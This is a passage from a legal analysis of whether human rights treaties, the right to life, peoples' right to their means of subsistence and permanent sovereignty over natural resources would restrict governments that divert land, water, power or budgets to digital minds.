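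If a country's own laws or customs already protect a right, Article 5(2) bars the government from restricting it on the pretext that the Covenant does not recognise that right or protects it less. Article 11, for instance, does not mention water, but a state whose constitution guarantees a right to water could not use that omission as an excuse to give the water to data centres.

### Regional treaties and emergencies

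The European Social Charter of 1961, Europe's main treaty on economic and social rights, lists more grounds for restricting rights than Article 4 of the ICESCR. States may restrict Charter rights by law where this is necessary in a democratic society to protect the rights and freedoms of others, the public interest, national security, public health or morals. A European government could therefore argue, as it could not under Article 4, that it was protecting rights its own law gave to digital minds, or that the public considered it immoral to neglect them. It would still have to prove that the restriction was necessary.

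The Protocol of San Salvador, a 1988 treaty for the Americas, is closer to the ICESCR. States may limit rights by law to preserve the general welfare in a democratic society, if the limits are not incompatible with the purpose and reason underlying those rights. "Preserving" welfare is arguably narrower than "promoting" it, and a state that closed clinics to create new digital minds would struggle to show that it was preserving the general welfare. The Protocol's preamble also bases essential rights on the attributes of the human person.

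Limiting a right in ordinary times is different from suspending it in an emergency, which lawyers call derogation. *Limitations and Derogations*, a chapter in a 2016 book on the Universal Declaration, points out that the ICCPR has separate rules for emergencies while the Declaration has none. Under Article 4 of the ICCPR, a state may derogate only in an officially proclaimed public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend certain rights, including the right to life. The drafters considered a broader definition covering threats to the people's "general welfare", but did not adopt it. A wish to improve the lives of digital minds would not meet the stricter test in Article 4.

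The ICESCR has no derogation clause. Philip Alston and Gerard Quinn found in 1987 that its drafters had never specifically discussed one. Some lawyers infer that states may not suspend these rights, since the Covenant already lets states take account of limited resources. Müller found that both states and the Committee tended to accept derogations from labour rights but not from most other economic and social rights, and especially not from the minimum core.

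The distinction may be weakening. In *Evaluating the Interpretation and Application of Article 4 by the CESCR* (2026), Cahill-Ripley suggests that the Committee is moving towards the ICCPR's emergency model when it assesses limits under the ICESCR. She asks whether this could allow states to limit rights more than before. A government might exploit this during an energy crisis by giving data centres priority over homes, though it would have to end that priority when the crisis was over.

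## The right to life and the conditions needed to live

The right to life in Article 6 of the ICCPR has no exception for the general welfare, and it binds the United States, which has not ratified the ICESCR. But governments wrote it mainly to stop states from killing people. It can be used against the budget transfer only if it also covers deaths from a lack of food, water or medicine.

### How the right came to cover living conditions

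Article 6(1) gives "every human being" an inherent right to life, requires the law to protect that right and forbids states to take anyone's life arbitrarily. Four of the article's other five paragraphs restrict the death penalty, and one concerns genocide. A lawyer reading only the text could easily conclude that a state complies as long as it does not kill people without good reason.

In General Comment 6 (1982), the Human Rights Committee complained that states had interpreted the right to life too narrowly, and it called for positive measures to protect life. But it described steps against malnutrition and epidemics only as "desirable".

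The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in *Villagrán Morales v. Guatemala* (1999). Police officers had killed five young people who lived on the streets of Guatemala City, after abducting and torturing four of them. The Court held that the right to life also prohibits states from blocking people's access to the conditions they need for a dignified existence. The murders violated the right to life even without this principle, but the Court soon applied it to cases in which the state had killed no one.

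In *Sawhoyamaxa v. Paraguay* (2006), an indigenous community that had lost its ancestral land was living beside a highway without clean water, enough food or regular medical care. Several members, most of them children, had died of preventable illnesses, and the Inter-American Court found that Paraguay had violated their right to life. The Court had found a violation on similar facts in *Yakye Axa v. Paraguay* (2005), although it lacked the evidence to hold the state responsible for particular deaths.

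The Human Rights Committee adopted a similar approach in General Comment 36, which replaced its earlier comments on the right to life. The law professor Le Moli (2020) reports that the drafting took three years and that the Committee adopted the text unanimously in 2018. Three paragraphs of the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019) matter most here:

- Under paragraph 3, people are entitled to be free from acts and omissions that may be expected to cause their "unnatural or premature death", and to enjoy a life with dignity.
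- Under paragraph 26, states should address general conditions in society that threaten life or prevent people from living with dignity, such as widespread hunger, extreme poverty and the loss of indigenous peoples' land. Where necessary, they should ensure that people get food, water, shelter, health care, electricity and sanitation without delay.
- In paragraph 62, the Committee counts environmental degradation and climate change among the most serious threats to life for present and future generations, and it asks states to use natural resources sustainably.

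The drafters chose the word "should" deliberately in these paragraphs. According to Le Moli, Yuval Shany, who led the later drafting, told his colleagues that they were sometimes on the borderline between obligations and best practices. Paragraph 26 is therefore weak evidence that a state breaks the law whenever some of its residents are homeless or hungry.

### When a risk to life becomes a violation

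No government can prevent every death, so courts needed a way to decide which deaths it must answer for. The usual starting point is *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. A teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot and wounded the boy and killed his father, and the family argued that the police should have stopped him. The Court asked two questions:

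1. Did the authorities know, or should they have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of particular people?
2. If so, did they fail to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it?

The family lost because the police had not had enough evidence of the danger beforehand.

In *Sawhoyamaxa*, the Inter-American Court applied a similar test to a whole community threatened by poverty rather than violence. It accepted that governments must choose between priorities, and that the duty to protect life must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. But Paraguay knew of the risk, since its president had declared a state of emergency in the community in 1999, and the aid it sent afterwards was inadequate.

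The Human Rights Committee asks whether a threat to life was reasonably foreseeable. It does not always require the threat to be immediate, and a state may violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. When the threat comes from private persons or companies, the state must take reasonable measures against it, as long as they do not burden the state disproportionately.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Toussaint v Canada* (2018) is the decision closest to the budget transfer, because it concerned access to a publicly funded service. Nell Toussaint had lived and worked in Canada for years without legal immigration status and was seriously ill. From 2009 to 2013, a federal health programme for refugees and certain other migrants did not cover her. Canada argued that she could use hospital emergency departments and community clinics, and that the Covenant did not oblige it to fund primary or preventive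 care.

The Committee agreed that the ICCPR contains no right to health as such. It still found a violation of Article 6, because Canadian courts had accepted that the lack of coverage put her life at serious risk despite the care she could get elsewhere. At a minimum, a state must provide access to existing health services that are reasonably available when a person would otherwise face a foreseeable risk of death. Canada also defended the exclusion as a way to encourage people to obey immigration law, but the Committee held that the exclusion was discriminatory because states may not distinguish between regular and irregular migrants when they protect life.

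### Pollution and climate change

How close a danger must be has mattered most in environmental cases. In *Portillo Cáceres v. Paraguay* (2019), which Le Moli describes, soybean growers sprayed pesticides beside small family farms. The chemicals contaminated streams, damaged crops, killed animals and poisoned residents, and a 26-year-old farmer died in 2011. A Paraguayan court ruled that year that the authorities had neglected their duties, but the spraying continued. The Human Rights Committee found that Paraguay had violated the right to life because it could have foreseen the threat and did not control it. In the land transfer, a state that let a mining company poison the people's water would be in a similar position.

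Later that year, the Committee reached the opposite result in *Teitiota v. New Zealand*. Ioane Teitiota had sought asylum because rising seas in Kiribati were contaminating fresh water and causing violent disputes over land, but New Zealand sent him back. The Committee accepted that unsafe water or a lack of food could in principle endanger life enough to make removal unlawful. But it would overturn New Zealand's assessment only if that assessment was clearly arbitrary or manifestly wrong. It found that Teitiota had not shown a real risk to his own life. He had suggested that Kiribati would become uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years, which the majority thought left time for protective measures. Two members dissented.

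In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), eight Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia had done too little to protect their low-lying islands from flooding and erosion. The UN Human Rights Committee found violations of their rights to home and family life and to their culture. A majority found no violation of the right to life, because the islanders did not yet face physical danger or extreme hardship and Australia still had time to act.

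The European Court also avoided deciding whether the right to life applied in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), a case that an association of older women brought over inadequate climate policy. It based its finding against Switzerland on the right to respect for private and family life. The Court explained that the right to life would apply only if the threat to life were serious, genuine and reasonably close in time. The International Court of Justice accepted in a 2025 advisory opinion that climate change can impair the right to life.

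In the European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the danger was already present because criminal groups had dumped, buried and burned waste on private land near Naples for decades. About 2.9 million people live in the area, where cancer rates are elevated and groundwater is polluted, according to the Court's press release *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping* (2025). The Court unanimously found that Italy had violated the right to life. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *In the Land of Fires, Italy has violated the right to life* lists Italy's failings as slow decontamination, weak criminal penalties, too little medical screening and poor public information.

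Francis Taylor Building's *Putting Out Fires* (2025), a note from a barristers' chambers, calls this the Court's first finding that environmental pollution violated the right to life. The Court did not require residents to prove that the waste had caused their own illnesses, because Italy had long known of the general risk. But it rejected claims from people who lived outside the officially listed municipalities. It gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to carry out general measures.

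These decisions would help residents affected by the budget transfer, since residents could complain before anyone died and without proving which of them would die. The decisions would be much less useful against a slow transfer. A government that planned to divert the water supply over 15 years could argue, as in *Teitiota* and *Billy*, that it still had time to prevent the harm.

### Whether the broad reading has definite content

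If traffic accidents, malaria, pollution and homelessness all engage the right to life, it is hard to tell what a state must do to comply. The term "dignity" adds to the difficulty, because people disagree about what a dignified life requires. The broad reading also seems to bring much of the ICESCR into a different treaty without allowing states to achieve those rights progressively. A country that chose not to join the ICESCR could then acquire similar duties through a general comment.

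Several governments raised concerns of this kind while the Committee was drafting General Comment 36. Australia, Denmark and the United States worried that the Committee was creating new obligations, and Canada questioned the idea of life with dignity. Shany replied that the Committee was explaining how it expected states to meet their existing obligations. He refused to reopen the question of dignity, which he considered one of the most important parts of the text.

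UN Geneva's *In Dialogue with Canada* (2026) reports that Canada's delegation told the Committee in March that it still disagreed with the reasoning in *Toussaint* and had closed the file. According to the Canadian Drug Policy Coalition (2026), which campaigns on the issue, Canada does not accept that the right to life obliges it to ensure essential health care or address homelessness. The coalition reads the Committee's report of 23 March as a rebuke to that position. ESCR-Net (2026), a human rights network that supported Toussaint's complaint, estimates that 500,000 irregular migrants in Canada still lack access to essential care. Toussaint died in 2023, and her mother is continuing a related claim in the Canadian courts.

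The duty has been fairly specific in practice, which is the best reply to the objection. In both *Toussaint* and *Portillo Cáceres*, the authorities had notice of a present danger and could have taken an identifiable step, such as admitting a patient to a programme or enforcing pesticide rules. The Committee referred to dignity in both decisions, but the facts also showed a threat to life. In *Yakye Axa*, the Inter-American Court went further and found a violation in the living conditions themselves. The objection is therefore strong against a general guarantee of a dignified life but much weaker against a duty not to take away what people need to survive.

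### When the budget transfer would violate the right to life

Most of the states in these cases had failed to help people or to control someone else, but in the budget transfer the state itself withdraws food support and orders utilities to divert water. The advance text of the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36 (2018) on article 6* defines deprivation of life as intentional or otherwise foreseeable and preventable harm that ends life, "caused by an act or omission". The state could not easily call any resulting deaths unpreventable, because its own decision to stop that support would have caused them.

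The point at which the state violates Article 6 depends on what it withdraws and what people have left:

- **Water.** A cut from 150 to 60 litres per person a day would not normally threaten life. Disconnecting a home that has no other safe source would do so within days.
- **Power.** A few hours without electricity are an inconvenience to most households, but they could kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home.
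- **Income.** A family that loses a benefit but can still buy food has no claim under Article 6. It probably does once the loss exposes it to what the Committee in *Teitiota* called indigence, deprivation of food and extreme precarity.
- **Health care.** The state would violate the right by ending treatment that a patient needs to stay alive, even if emergency departments remained open.

In each case, the violation can occur as soon as officials fail to prevent a danger they should have foreseen. Closing a clinic would itself be an act with foreseeable deadly consequences, which weakens any argument a government might make that it can avoid the duty this way because *Toussaint* protects access only to "existing" services.

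Article 6 therefore protects less than the ICESCR does. A state could close schools, let housing deteriorate and reduce most people's living standards without endangering anyone's life. Transferring unowned resources would probably not violate Article 6 either, because it puts no living person at risk.

Residents may also have trouble bringing a case. The Committee hears complaints only from people whom a policy affects personally, and only against states that have accepted its complaints procedure, which the United States has not done.

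### Why a government cannot suspend the right

The Committee calls the right to life the supreme right because people cannot enjoy any other right without effective protection of their lives. Governments cannot suspend it, even in an emergency. Death is permanent, whereas a government can restore a benefit or lift a ban on strikes when a crisis ends.

The right to life is not absolute, since Article 6 forbids only "arbitrary" deprivation of life. The UN Human Rights Committee judges whether a deprivation is arbitrary partly by whether it was reasonable, necessary and proportionate. An emergency can affect that judgment and also reduce the positive measures a state must take. During a war, for example, a government might lawfully ration electricity in a way that puts some people at greater risk.

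A government might argue that a transfer was proportionate because enormous benefits to digital minds outweighed some human deaths. If it intended the deaths, this argument would fail, because the Committee allows intentional killing only where it is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. Greater well-being for digital minds does not meet that condition. The government also could not easily justify the transfer as saving digital lives, since Article 6 protects the lives of human beings.

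If the government foresaw the deaths but did not intend them, the test is less strict. But the Committee generally treats a deprivation of life as arbitrary if it is inconsistent with international law, and the budget transfer already violates the ICESCR. Residents of the United States, which is not a party to that treaty, would instead have to show that the transfer was unreasonable and disproportionate in itself, or that it discriminated against the poor.

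China has not ratified the ICCPR, so residents there would have to rely on customary law, which forbids every state from taking life arbitrarily. Customary law less clearly includes the broader duties on food, water and health care that the Committee describes, because Canada and other states have openly resisted them.

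## The right of peoples not to be deprived of their means of subsistence

The rights to food, housing and life belong to individuals, whereas common Article 1 of the two Covenants protects peoples as groups. Its second paragraph ends: "In no case may a people be deprived of its own means of subsistence." The rules on food and housing make allowance for scarce resources, and the right to life prohibits only "arbitrary" deprivation, but this sentence has neither qualification. However, the Covenants do not define its key terms, and few decisions interpret them.

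### A strict rule after a qualified one

The sentence before it is much weaker. *Self-Determination*, a compilation of treaty provisions, reprints the whole paragraph. The first sentence allows peoples to "freely dispose of their natural wealth and resources" for their own ends, but without prejudice to obligations under international law and under economic co-operation for mutual benefit. A people with an oilfield may therefore still have to respect a treaty that protects foreign investors in it. Summers (2019), in *The Right of Peoples to Self-Determination in Article 1*, describes the first sentence as a balance between these interests and the last as an ultimate guarantee that applies whatever the balance.

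Chile originally proposed a text that gave peoples "permanent sovereignty" over their resources and said that no claim by another state could justify depriving a people of its means of subsistence. *The Right to Freely Dispose of Natural Resources* (Gilbert, 2013) recounts that Western industrialised states opposed this text, and that several governments feared it would sanction the seizure of foreign property. The drafters dropped "permanent sovereignty" and added the qualifications about co-operation and international law. They also removed the reference to other states, which widened the ban to cover deprivation on any ground. A government therefore could not avoid the ban by arguing that digital minds are not a state.

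### What the drafters meant by deprivation

Delegates gave few examples of what the sentence would forbid. Summers cites two from November 1955 in *Property Rights and the Protection of Subsistence in Article 1(2)*. The Saudi delegate said the aim was to prevent "a weak or penniless government from seriously compromising a country's future" by granting economic concessions, as had often happened in the nineteenth century. Three days later, El Salvador's delegate mentioned the removal of a tribe from its ancestral land in Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania.

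In the Saudi example, the people's own government signs the agreement, so a government's consent cannot be a complete defence. Part of the harm lies in the future, which suggests that a people need not already be starving for the right to be violated. The Tanganyika example suggests that the victim can be a community within a larger territory and that taking its land may be enough. But remarks by individual delegates are weak evidence of what all the negotiating governments intended, and neither delegate was thinking of a government that had the means to feed its people but preferred to benefit someone else.

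"Means of subsistence" ordinarily refers to what people live from, such as fields, herds or wages, rather than to the food itself. Suppose a state gave all of a people's farmland to digital minds and delivered enough food to every household each week. Nobody would go hungry, but the people would have lost its fields and would depend on deliveries that the state could stop. The word "own" in "its own means of subsistence" supports calling this deprivation.

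A government could reply that a guaranteed income is also a means of subsistence, and that people in cities already live on wages and pensions rather than land. This is plausible for city dwellers whose income has strong legal protection, but much less so for herders who would be exchanging land they control for a promise of income.

### The clause that states added in 1966

Article 25 of the ICESCR and Article 47 of the ICCPR also forbid interpreting either Covenant in a way that impairs what both articles call the inherent right of peoples to use their natural wealth and resources "fully and freely".

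Fourteen states proposed this clause after the drafters had adopted Article 1. According to Gilbert, supporters thought the qualifications in Article 1(2) would let foreign powers keep exploiting poorer countries. Ethiopia's delegate said those powers did so "under the cloak of technical assistance". The British delegate, Lady Gaitskell, objected that the proposal contradicted Article 1 and would make the Covenant impossible to interpret. It passed by 75 votes to four, with 20 abstentions, and the ICCPR version followed a month later with less discussion.

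Gaitskell had a point, because Article 1 qualifies the right to resources and the later clause does not. The clause is still useful as a rule of interpretation. A government that relied on the "general welfare" in Article 4 of the ICESCR to take a people's resources would be interpreting the Covenant as impairing the people's right. But the clause does not mention subsistence or settle who exercises the right when a people and its government disagree.

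### Who counts as a people

Summers distinguishes three ways to understand a people, and each protects something different:

- **A population of individuals.** A people is everyone in a state, and its rights are the sum of their individual rights. A government violates the people's right when it violates individual rights on a large enough scale. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights reasoned in this way about the right to development after militia attacks in Darfur.
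- **A community with shared property.** A people can be a group within a state that holds land in common and needs it to survive. The right then protects that group against its own government.
- **A nation represented by its state.** A people is again the whole population, but the state exercises its rights. The right mainly protects national control of resources against foreigners, and the state may restrict private property in order to use them. Even so, the UN's 1962 resolution on permanent sovereignty requires it to act for the people's well-being.

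The two committees have not chosen between these. When reviewing states' reports, they have applied Article 1 most often to indigenous peoples, but the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has also applied it more widely. In 2008 it raised extreme poverty in the general population of Nicaragua. In 2015 it raised the Kurdish regional government's seizure of Assyrian property in Iraq, and expressed concern about small farmers and herders in Sudan whose land the state might give to investors. In General Comment 15 (2002), it used Article 1(2) to call for adequate water for subsistence farming and for the livelihoods of indigenous peoples.

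Summers concludes that these groups are alike in how easily they can lose their means of subsistence. He treats them as vulnerable sections of a state's people, so he does not have to call every group of farmers a people in its own right. This approach is good enough for raising a concern with a government but harder to use in deciding a case, because the decision-maker must say how large a section has to lose its livelihood before the people as a whole has been deprived.

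### Why there are so few decisions

The Human Rights Committee hears complaints about every right in the ICCPR except those in Article 1. In 1984 it decided its first case on the subject, in which the grand captain of the Mikmaq Tribal Society accused Canada of denying his people self-determination. The Committee rejected the complaint because he had not shown that the society had authorised him to represent it. This left open whether an authorised leader could succeed.

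The Committee ruled this out in two later cases. In *Kitok v. Sweden* (1988), where a Sámi man claimed a right to herd reindeer, it held that an individual cannot claim to be the victim of a violation of Article 1. *Lubicon Lake Band v. Canada* (1990) concerned oil and gas development on land claimed by a Cree band in Alberta. The complainant, Bernard Ominayak, was the band's chief, but the Committee refused to consider Article 1, explaining that the procedure covers only the individual rights in Articles 6 to 27. It instead found a violation of Article 27, which protects the culture of people who belong to minorities.

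Summers points out that the Committee's refusal to let individuals complain about violations of a people's rights is stricter than the protocol that created the complaints procedure, which covers "any of the rights set forth in the Covenant". The Committee is cautious because a group that it declared to be a people might use the decision to seek independence. Because it rejects these complaints, it has never had to decide which groups are peoples.

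The Human Rights Committee uses Article 1 to interpret other rights, and it has protected subsistence indirectly under Article 27. In *Poma Poma v. Peru* (2009), it held that measures affecting an indigenous community's resources must be proportionate "so as not to endanger the very survival of the community and its members".

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights took a different approach when its members discussed a complaints procedure in 1996. They did not want to encourage secession but were reluctant to exclude Article 1 completely. They decided that people should be able to complain about the economic, social and cultural side of self-determination. Philip Alston, who chaired the discussion, gave the protection of a people's means of subsistence as an example.

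The procedure came into force in 2013. By 2024, only 29 of the Covenant's 172 parties had accepted it, according to the *2024 Yearbook of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, an annual review by the human rights organisation GI-ESCR. Complainants must be victims or act on behalf of victims, so they still have to show their connection to a right that belongs to a people. Summers suggests that a community's leaders could complain with its consent, or that its members could show that violations of their own rights to food, water or housing together amount to a violation of the people's right.

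### *J.T. and Others v. Finland*

The Committee used Article 1 in *J.T. and Others v. Finland* (2024), a case brought by reindeer herders from the Kova-Labba Siida, a semi-nomadic Sámi community in the far north. The journalist Tristan Ahtone reported that the Geological Survey of Finland, a government agency, had applied to explore for gold, copper and iron in Sámi herding areas. Finland granted an exploration permit and reserved a further area without a proper impact assessment or the community's free, prior and informed consent. The Sámi Parliament describes the 2016 permit as the first of its kind in the Sámi region under a new mining law.

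The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights addressed two complaints in *Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2024). According to a summary by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *UN treaty bodies issue three views concerning granting of mineral exploration permits*, the Committee found a violation of the right to take part in cultural life, both on its own and in combination with self-determination, non-discrimination and the right to an adequate standard of living.

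*Finland must respect the rights of Sámi Indigenous people to traditional lands*, an article from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), reports that Finland had not legally recognised the Sámi's rights to their traditional lands, which are also the basis of their livelihood and income. The Committee considered that this prevented them from exercising their rights to land and natural resources on an equal footing with others.

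The Committee called on Finland to:

- review the permit and the reservation on the basis of the complainants' consent and an independent impact assessment;
- provide effective reparation and prevent similar violations;
- begin legally recognising indigenous peoples' rights to their traditional lands, including through collective ownership.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child (2024) found related violations in a complaint by three sisters from the same community.

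Laura Dehaibi, a law professor at Université Laval, thinks the decision could eventually change land and housing rights for other communities. It helps people who face the early stages of a land transfer, because the Committee found that Finland violated the Covenant at the exploration stage. But the Committee used Article 1 only to support an individual right to culture and did not find a violation of Article 1 alone, so the case does not establish how much of its livelihood a people must lose before the state has deprived it of its means of subsistence.

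### *SERAC v. Nigeria*

Complaints about peoples' rights are easier to bring under the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a 1981 treaty, because complainants do not have to be victims themselves. In *SERAC v. Nigeria* (2001), two organisations brought a case about the Ogoni, an ethnic group in the oil-producing Niger Delta. The African Commission found that the government and the state oil company had destroyed and contaminated the Ogoni's sources of food, including water, soil and crops, in violation of their right to food. It also found that Nigeria had violated Article 21 by failing to protect the Ogoni's right to dispose freely of their wealth and natural resources.

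Article 21 of the African Charter differs from the Covenants in two ways that matter for digital minds. It forbids depriving a people of its right to its resources, not just of its means of subsistence. It also requires that the right be exercised "in the exclusive interest of the people". An African government that gave minerals to digital minds for their own sake would have trouble meeting this requirement, unless it could show that the digital minds were part of the people.

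The Commission has applied Article 21 less strictly than it is written. Summers notes that in *SERAC* the Commission based its finding of a violation on violations of individual rights. In the later *Endorois* case against Kenya, it accepted that a state may restrict the right in the public interest.

### The land transfer and the budget transfer

Article 1(2) applies most clearly to the land transfer, because the people would lose all the land it lives from. If a community within a state can be a people, the state violates the article by licensing the company, and probably also by letting an unlicensed company move in. Article 1(3) requires states to promote self-determination as well as respect it, and Nigeria was responsible partly because it had failed to protect the Ogoni.

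If only the state's whole population counted as a people, one community's loss would not deprive a people of its means of subsistence, because most residents would still have their farms and jobs. The state could then treat the loss as an acceptable result of developing the nation's resources. The committees' practice supports counting such a community as a people, at least when it is indigenous or tribal.

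The state might offer compensation. Both committees increasingly call for "adequate" compensation when people lose land, and they have accepted replacement land as one form. If the people could live from the new land, they would arguably no longer be deprived of their means of subsistence. A single cash payment based on the market price of poor pasture would be much less likely to replace a livelihood.

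The budget transfer is harder to challenge under Article 1(2). Most residents keep their incomes and property, and those who lose the most are not a separate people. They would have to argue that the state has deprived the national population by depriving one section of it. The Committee's concern about poverty in Nicaragua gives this argument some support, but a concern about a state's report is not a finding of a treaty violation. Individual residents would do better to rely on Article 11 of the ICESCR if their state is a party.

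The argument would become stronger as cuts to water and power spread. If data centres took so much of both that farms and workplaces closed across the country, the whole population would lose its means of subsistence. Subsistence farmers who lost their irrigation water could object much earlier, because General Comment 15 specifically connects their water to Article 1(2).

Transferring unowned resources would not normally violate the clause, because no people depends on the Moon or the deep seabed for its subsistence. That would change if seabed mining destroyed fish that a coastal people depended on.

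### How close the clause comes to an absolute bar

As worded, the subsistence clause is the closest the two Covenants come to an absolute bar on taking resources from people. A state too poor to provide housing might have a defence under Article 2(1) of the ICESCR, but "in no case" leaves no obvious room for a similar defence. The well-being of digital minds, however great, would not justify an exception either.

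States may be able to limit or avoid this right in several ways. The ICCPR does not list Article 1 among the rights that a state may never suspend in an emergency. A state that is also a party to the ICESCR would struggle to use this gap, because that treaty contains the same sentence and no power to suspend it, but the United States is not a party to the ICESCR. Gilbert notes that India and Bangladesh have made reservations restricting Article 1 to peoples under foreign occupation, so their own populations might not be able to rely on it. States could also try to amend the rule. In 2024 the International Court of Justice called self-determination a peremptory norm, which a treaty cannot override, but it was referring to foreign occupation.

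The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights could also weaken the clause through the test it uses to decide complaints. When the Committee examines a restriction closely, GI-ESCR explains, it asks whether the restriction has a legitimate objective, interferes as little as possible and imposes a burden proportionate to its benefit. If the Committee applied this test to the subsistence clause, a government could argue that the benefit to digital minds was enormous. But the drafters wrote "in no case", which is inconsistent with an exception for large enough benefits. Proportionality is better suited to deciding how far a state may interfere with a people's resources before it threatens their means of subsistence.

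The clause probably protects more than bare survival. In cases on communal land such as *Saramaka v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has treated "subsistence" and "survival" as interchangeable, using them to cover a community's physical survival, its culture and its ability to pass that culture on to later generations. The Court was interpreting the right to property in another treaty, though it drew on common Article 1 to do so. But a ban without exceptions is easier to accept if it covers little, because states will ask for exceptions more often the more wealth "means of subsistence" includes. Summers therefore regards the clause as a minimum guarantee.

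A wealthy people could therefore lose a great deal before the clause applied. If digital minds took 90% of a country's minerals but left its people with productive land, secure water and enough control over both to support themselves, they would still have their means of subsistence. Any protection for the minerals would have to come from the people's wider right to dispose of their resources.

### Whether a people can agree to give up its livelihood

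A people might itself vote to give its land to digital minds, believing the minds would benefit more from it. Article 1(2) lets peoples dispose of their wealth "for their own ends", and generosity can be one of those ends. A people that freely gives its land away has arguably not "been deprived" of it.

The contrary argument is that "in no case" includes cases in which the people agrees. The Saudi delegate worried about decisions that compromise a country's future, and a popular vote can compromise it as much as a government's decision can. If subsistence includes what later generations need, the people alive today may have no power to give all of it away. Neither committee has settled the point. The committees have sometimes told states to seek indigenous peoples' consent to projects on their land and sometimes to obtain it. These statements concern when a state needs consent and do not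 establish that consent makes every loss lawful.

Relying on consent would also require deciding who can consent for a people. In *Mahuika v. New Zealand* (2000), members of seven Māori tribes objected that an agreement between the government and a majority of tribes violated their rights. The Human Rights Committee held that distinguishing the rights of particular members from those of the group requires a "reasonable and objective justification". A vote to give up everything the group lives from would be hard to justify to a minority that wanted to keep its share.

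Even a unanimous vote would not end the state's duties to individuals, who would still have their own rights to food and to life. If the people later had nothing to live on, the state would still have to help them, including children born after the vote.

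## Permanent sovereignty over natural resources

Under the principle of permanent sovereignty over natural resources, states and peoples control the natural wealth of their territory, such as minerals, forests and water, and decide who may extract it and on what terms. They do not have to be poor or need the resource. Unlike the subsistence clause, the principle might therefore protect minerals that a people can live without.

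Governments developed the principle of permanent sovereignty over natural resources mainly to deal with foreign powers and companies. The law is fairly clear when a foreign power takes a country's resources for digital minds, but whether a government may give away its own country's resources for them depends largely on whether those resources belong to the state or to its people.

### Colonial concessions

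International law once allowed European powers to acquire other peoples' resources through conquest, unequal treaties and the doctrine of discovery, under which Europeans could claim land by finding and settling it even if other people already lived there (Gümplová, 2020, *Sovereignty over natural resources*). Trading companies such as the British East India Company gained commercial privileges and powers of government through treaties, force and concessions, which are contracts that let a company extract a resource or run a trade, often for decades.

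While governments were drafting the Covenants, El Salvador's delegate cited Nauru, a Pacific island whose only natural wealth was phosphate. A British company was extracting it at a rate that would force the islanders to move elsewhere in about 50 years. Wenar and Gilbert (2020), in *Fighting the Resource Curse*, infer that slow extraction can violate a people's rights if it leaves them with nothing to live on later. Nauru later sued Australia, which had administered the island, and the two countries settled in 1993 before the International Court of Justice ruled on the merits.

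Independence did not automatically end these arrangements, because foreign states and companies expected new governments to honour old contracts and respect existing property rights. Schrijver explains in *Self-determination of peoples and sovereignty over natural wealth and resources* that developing countries wanted legal protection against such claims. In 1952, on Uruguay's initiative, the UN General Assembly recognised each country's right "freely to use and exploit" its natural resources. It later set up a nine-member commission to study the subject, and the commission's work led to Resolution 1803.

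### Resolution 1803

The General Assembly adopted Resolution 1803, the Declaration on Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources, on 14 December 1962. The vote was 87 to two, with 12 abstentions, and only France and South Africa voted against. The text is a compromise between countries that wanted control of their resources and countries whose companies had invested in them:

- A country may set the conditions on which foreigners explore for and extract its resources, and may restrict or prohibit these activities.
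- It must share the profits with investors in the proportions that both sides freely agreed.
- It may nationalise foreign property for reasons of public utility, security or national interest, but it must pay "appropriate" compensation.
- It must observe foreign investment agreements in good faith.

Developing and industrialised countries could both accept the word "appropriate" for compensation in Resolution 1803 because it did not fix an amount. Many developing countries supported the Calvo doctrine, which holds that foreign investors should receive the same treatment as citizens and take their disputes to local courts. Industrialised countries wanted an international minimum standard, and the United States had long demanded "prompt, adequate and effective" payment. Under the resolution, an owner who disputes the compensation must try the local courts first, and international arbitration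 requires an agreement between the parties.

Paragraph 1 of Resolution 1803 matters most for digital minds. It gives permanent sovereignty to "peoples and nations" and requires them to exercise it for their national development and for "the well-being of the people of the State concerned". Article 4 of the ICESCR leaves open whose general welfare counts, but this clause refers to the people of a particular state. A government could not satisfy it by making digital minds in another country happier. If the minds ran on computers in its own country, the government would have to argue that they belonged to its people. The UN Charter's drafting records offer little support for that argument. Dam-de Jong (2013), in *International law and governance of natural resources in conflict and post-conflict situations*, cites a 1945 memorandum that describes "peoples" as "groups of human beings". The memorandum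 concerned the Charter, not Resolution 1803, but the resolution builds on the Charter's principle of self-determination.

The well-being clause is not binding, because General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations. It is also imprecise, because the resolution does not define well-being or set the share of the benefits that the people must receive. If the clause were binding and precise, it would be a serious obstacle to giving resources to digital minds.

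### The New International Economic Order

In May 1974, soon after oil exporters sharply raised prices, the General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order without a vote. Developing countries wanted better prices for raw materials, more aid and easier access to technology. The declaration also affirmed every state's full permanent sovereignty over its natural resources, including a right to nationalise them. As Wenar and Gilbert point out, it dealt with states' claims against other states and left out peoples' claims against their own governments.

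The UN General Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States in December 1974, by 120 votes to six, with ten abstentions. The Charter kept the phrase "appropriate compensation", but it let a state that nationalised property take account of its own laws and any circumstances it considered relevant when setting the amount. That state's courts would settle disputes over compensation unless the states concerned agreed on another method. The United States, the United Kingdom and West Germany were among the six that voted against the Charter, objecting that the country taking the property would decide how much it owed.

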